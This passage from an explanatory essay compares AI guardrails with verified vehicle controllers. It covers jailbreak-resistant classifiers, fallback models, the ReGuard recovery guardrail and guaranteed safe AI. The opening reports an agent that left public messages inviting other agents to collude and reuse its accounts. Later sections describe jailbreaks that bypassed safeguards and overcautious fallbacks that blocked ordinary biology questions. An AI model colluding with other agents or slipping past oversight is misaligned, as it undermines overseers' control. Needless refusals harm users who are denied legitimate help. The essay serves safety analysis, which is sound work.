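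The incident also shows how an agent can undermine a certificate based on logs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Baheri and Wei's calculation assumes that a call has the same odds in every task. If one task can leave accounts behind for the next, those odds change, and the engineers need either another fact that records the leftover accounts or a gateway that stops the agent from leaving anything behind.

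## Chat assistants: whether a language model needs a filter outside itself

A gateway can stop a software agent's tool call before it runs. A chat assistant in its simplest form outputs only text, and any harm comes later, when somebody reads the text and acts on it. A checker would therefore have to judge the text itself. Companies put checkers around their assistants, but most of these are also language models, and nobody has proved them correct.

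### Text compared with a moving vehicle

Harmful text is harder to define in advance than a car collision. The warning "never mix bleach with ammonia" protects most readers but could help a poisoner. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), who have tried language models in autism therapy and in schools, note in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that the same reply can support a person in one context and harm them in another. Only some harms can be defined clearly, such as disclosing another customer's account number.

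The consequences are also harder to predict. The cart's checker can calculate the cart's position and speed 0.1 seconds from now with two short equations, but no equation describes what a reader will do with an answer. Harm can also build up over many replies that are each acceptable. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a support chatbot instructed to recommend professional help to anyone at risk. It may fail to do so when the signs build up over several turns, and a checker that reads one reply at a time could miss them too.

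Fallbacks are easier for chat assistants than for cars, because an assistant can usually decline to answer at any moment without causing harm, while a car is still moving after its checker rejects a trajectory. But a bare refusal wastes time in some emergencies. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, for example, needs to be told to call emergency services.

The last difference is the checker's complexity. A few lines of arithmetic can check a neural network of any size if the only question is whether a cart can still stop. A general checker for text has to handle paraphrase, foreign languages and code words, and only a learned model can do that. That model can be smaller than the assistant, but it is still too complex to verify.

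Text filters also face deliberate attacks, unlike a car's checker dealing with a natural hazard such as fog. People search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and they can try again after every failure.

### Classifiers on prompts and replies

The usual outer layer is a classifier, a model that scores how likely text is to be harmful and blocks it above some threshold. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", from 2025, used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the reply as the assistant wrote it. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut the success rate of advanced jailbreaks to 4.4%, from 86% when the assistant had only its own training to stop them.

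A 4.4% success rate is still high if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 16 of them would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker's failures tend to resemble each other. But a jailbreak that works once may work again on other questions, and researchers call it universal if it works on most of the questions in a field.

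Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic improved the system. The first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to the computing cost. Its output classifier also read replies without the questions, so attackers could get harmful replies that looked innocent by themselves. The team made three changes:

1. **Context.** A single "exchange classifier" reads the reply together with the prompt.
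2. **Two stages.** A cheap classifier screens everything and passes on only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate one.
3. **Probes.** The first stage becomes a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the assistant computes anyway while writing. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

Paid testers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that extracted answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

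| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost, first version = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1.5 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.28 |
| Two stages with probes | Lowest rate of any system tested | Under 0.04 |

The exchange classifier's rate is about half that of the first version, but with so few jailbreaks, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The two-stage system had a similar rate, which makes the improvement more believable, although the testers' questions and rewards had changed by then.

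The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Based on the 23% figure, it uses about 1% as much computation as the assistant itself. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. This is good evidence that such attacks take a lot of effort, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. Experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

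The probes also make the filter less independent of the assistant. If an attack disguises a request so well that the assistant's internal numbers show no sign of danger, the probe will miss it, and the separate classifier in the second stage will never see it. Anthropic can reduce this risk by setting the first stage to send anything slightly suspicious to the second. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers pick up partly different signals, but this difference helps only with exchanges that reach the second stage.

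### Falling back to a weaker model

Until recently, a blocked request got a refusal. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has something closer to the fallback controller of a Simplex design. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. The user is told about the switch. Anthropic reported that the fallback replied in fewer than 5% of sessions.

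That figure is per session, and a session can contain many exchanges, so it is not comparable with the 0.05% above. If a typical session had 20 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of triggering the fallback, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per exchange. This is still about five times the 0.05% rate, partly because the classifiers cover more topics and partly because Anthropic deliberately made them cautious.

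The Boeing 777's secondary controller is trustworthy because it has decades of service, whereas Opus 4.8 is a safer choice than Fable 5 mainly because it is less capable. Routing a request to Opus therefore limits how much help an attacker can get, but does not make the answer harmless. In Anthropic's published hacking tests, Fable 5 made no progress with the classifiers on, but those tests ran in a mode that blocked replies instead of passing requests to Opus. They are therefore not evidence about how well the classifiers and fallback work together.

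Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the bypass revealed little, though the fallback might have revealed just as much.

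Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls its "safety margin", so that a minor jailbreak gets an attacker only into this buffer and not as far as the dangerous material. This resembles the buffer that keeps an F-16 above the terrain, but engineers can measure the F-16's buffer in feet. A classifier's margin is a difference in scores, and a cleverly worded request can cross it in a single step.

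Such caution can also keep a model from answering ordinary questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the earlier fallbacks had therefore come from requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer, such as questions about symptoms or lab results.

A fallback can also mislead users who don't know it has been triggered. Fable 5 originally had another safeguard that restricted its help with developing advanced language models without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, then decided to make it visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Unlike a pilot, who can feel a system like Guardrails taking over, a researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may take it for the model's best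 and build on it.

By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the misuse classifiers it uses as filters, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Nolan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

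The pause points to a basic difference from the cart, whose braking test stays valid however good or bad its advisor becomes. A text filter has to improve each time the model does, because a miss rate of one dangerous request in 100 may be acceptable for a model that can barely help an attacker and far too high for one that can plan the whole attack.

### A guardrail that predicts outcomes

Most classifiers judge a text by its content. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, borrowed from control theory, that judges a text by its predicted consequences and replaces a dangerous output with a better one instead of refusing.

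Engineers first define failure as an outcome in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and write a margin ℓ that measures how far the present state *s* is from failure. The safety value is then

*V* = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(*s*))

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so *V* is the closest the system will come to failure if it follows the best policy from now on. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable. For the cart, *V* is the distance left after full braking, which we can calculate exactly with arithmetic.

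A simplified version of their shopping task shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose an assistant has a budget of $50 and a cart with items costing $30, $25, $20, $15 and $5, for a total of $95. It can remove two items before checkout, and the margin is the amount left in the budget at that point:

- remove the $30 and $25 items: the cart costs $40, so the margin is $10
- remove the $5 item, then the $30 item: the cart costs $60, so the margin is −$10

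Removing the $5 item in the first step lowers the total, so a checker that looks one step ahead might approve it. But after that step, no second choice can bring the total within budget, and *V* has already fallen to −$10.

Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a system that works through text, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small, 1-billion-parameter language model to estimate it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The same training produces a recovery policy, which chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, lets the main model's action through if its estimated value is positive and otherwise substitutes the recovery action. ReGuard does not need access to the main model's weights, so one guardrail can protect several models.

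In the driving test, a model read a text description of a simulated car's surroundings and chose whether to steer left, right or straight on. The table compares ReGuard's recovery policy with other models that steered all the time:

| Model steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Small model trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
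| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Controller with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |

The GPT models had no training for this task, and current models would probably do better. The third row is a more informative comparison because that model was also trained for the task, but on another model's safety label for each action rather than on the action's outcome.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a guardrail for three Llama models, where it intervened only when it predicted danger. They compared it with a classifier in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used filter that can only stop the model. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it flagged danger, whereas a real car would have kept rolling. The classifier also got no more cars to the goal than the unprotected models did. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because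 the classifier checked only one step ahead and often flagged danger too late for the car to recover.

The shopping test used a $50 budget and eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget on seven, while the small model that ReGuard was built from did so on five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence for the method, and GPT-4o did as well as ReGuard without special training.

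The third experiment is the closest to a chat assistant, because the model could only advise the driver, which was played by another language model. When ReGuard stepped in if it judged the driver's intended action dangerous, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a stubborn driver that listened only to advice that seemed urgent, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. But ReGuard was given the correct steering action, so the experiment tested how well it could persuade the driver rather than whether it could work out that action itself. With the stubborn driver, it learned to stress the danger and write the safe action in capitals, and a guardrail rewarded for persuasion might also learn to exaggerate.

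A learned value function does not prove that a system is safe. ReGuard uses the same formula as verified controllers, but a neural network estimates the values, and some estimates were badly wrong. In the driving test, when an action led to a state from which the recovery policy would fail, ReGuard detected the danger only 56% of the time. It overestimated its ability to recover, which is one of the worst errors a checker can make because it delays intervention until the fallback no longer works.

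The method also needs a simulator that identifies what went wrong. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks lack one. A shopping site is easy to simulate, but a simulator for general chat would have to predict what millions of people do with the answers they get.

### Outside or inside

The first argument for outer layers is that Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks that got past the model's own training. Developers can also test an outer layer separately, replace it within weeks, as Anthropic did in June, and remove it for chosen users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Replays of the Mythos 5 incident showed that a model's own judgement is less dependable.

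The best objection to these outer layers is that they are learned models themselves. They can miss the same attacks as the assistant, especially when one company builds both from similar data, and they usually have less information about the conversation. A classifier therefore doesn't count as a verified controller, but even a fallible one helps if it catches attacks that the assistant misses, as Anthropic's did.

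Those who would put safety inside the model argue that it depends on understanding what text means. Unlike a filter that can only block or reroute, an assistant that understands why a question is dangerous can answer the harmless part, ask what the user is trying to do, or notice that someone has become more distressed over the past hour. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a system's intelligence and judgement cannot be separated. Researchers working on robot guardrails are divided over similar arguments.

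The best argument for an external filter is that training cannot enforce good judgement. As Ramnauth and colleagues point out, training examples cover a tiny part of an effectively unlimited range of conversations, so any assurance is statistical. That is acceptable when a failure means a clumsy answer about a bad day at work, but much less so when it means giving instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon, since even one such failure may be too many.

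Ball and colleagues also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that language models can exist for which no efficient outside filter can tell harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. This does not rule out filters for narrow rules that a program can check, and they note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. If a bank's assistant may choose only among 200 replies approved by the bank's staff, a short program can verify that every reply is on the list, however the model was built. That program is a shield in the full sense, but the assistant cannot discuss anything the staff did not foresee.

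Ramnauth and colleagues describe this as a choice between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement with limited scope. A general assistant needs both. Outer classifiers make most sense for a few severe harms that determined people will try to cause, and exact rules make most sense for whatever a program can check. For advice, tone and harm that builds up slowly, most of the protection will have to come from the model's own judgement, because no current filter can replace it.

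### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend the standard of proof used for verified controllers to AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **Specification.** A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
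- **Verifier.** A procedure that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that limits the probability of failure.

The cart has all three: its equations of motion, the rule that it must not hit the wall, and the proof about braking. The goal of the proposal is to provide the same three things for systems in far more complicated surroundings.

The main objections concern the world model and the specification. A proof about a chat assistant would need a model of how people respond to what they read, and nobody has an accurate enough one. The specification would have to define harm, and even RoboGuard's suggested rule against blocking an exit let a robot stop in the doorway. If either part is wrong, the proof is correct but irrelevant, as with the drone that was proved safe in a model without wind. Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty and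 that people can inspect a written specification, unlike a network's weights. These replies are sound for a power grid but much weaker for conversation, because a world model that included all the uncertainty about how readers respond would let the verifier approve very little.

Another objection is that proofs about large systems may be too hard to produce, but this is becoming less serious because AI systems can now write many proofs themselves and a small, trusted program can check them. Proof checking also helps answer a doubt that Ball and colleagues raise about using one AI to guard another. They ask why the guard shouldn't do the whole job if it has to be as capable as the system it watches. A proof checker does not have to be that capable, because checking a proof is easier than finding one, just as checking that a list is in order is easier than sorting it. But proof checking works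 only after someone has turned "harmless" into a statement that can be proved.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, backs this approach through a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. The original plan combined mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. By late 2025, ARIA appears to have shifted the emphasis to the tools and dropped a large grant planned for the machine-learning part. The intended applications include balancing electricity grids, where engineers already have equations that predict how the grid will behave and measurable limits to stay within.
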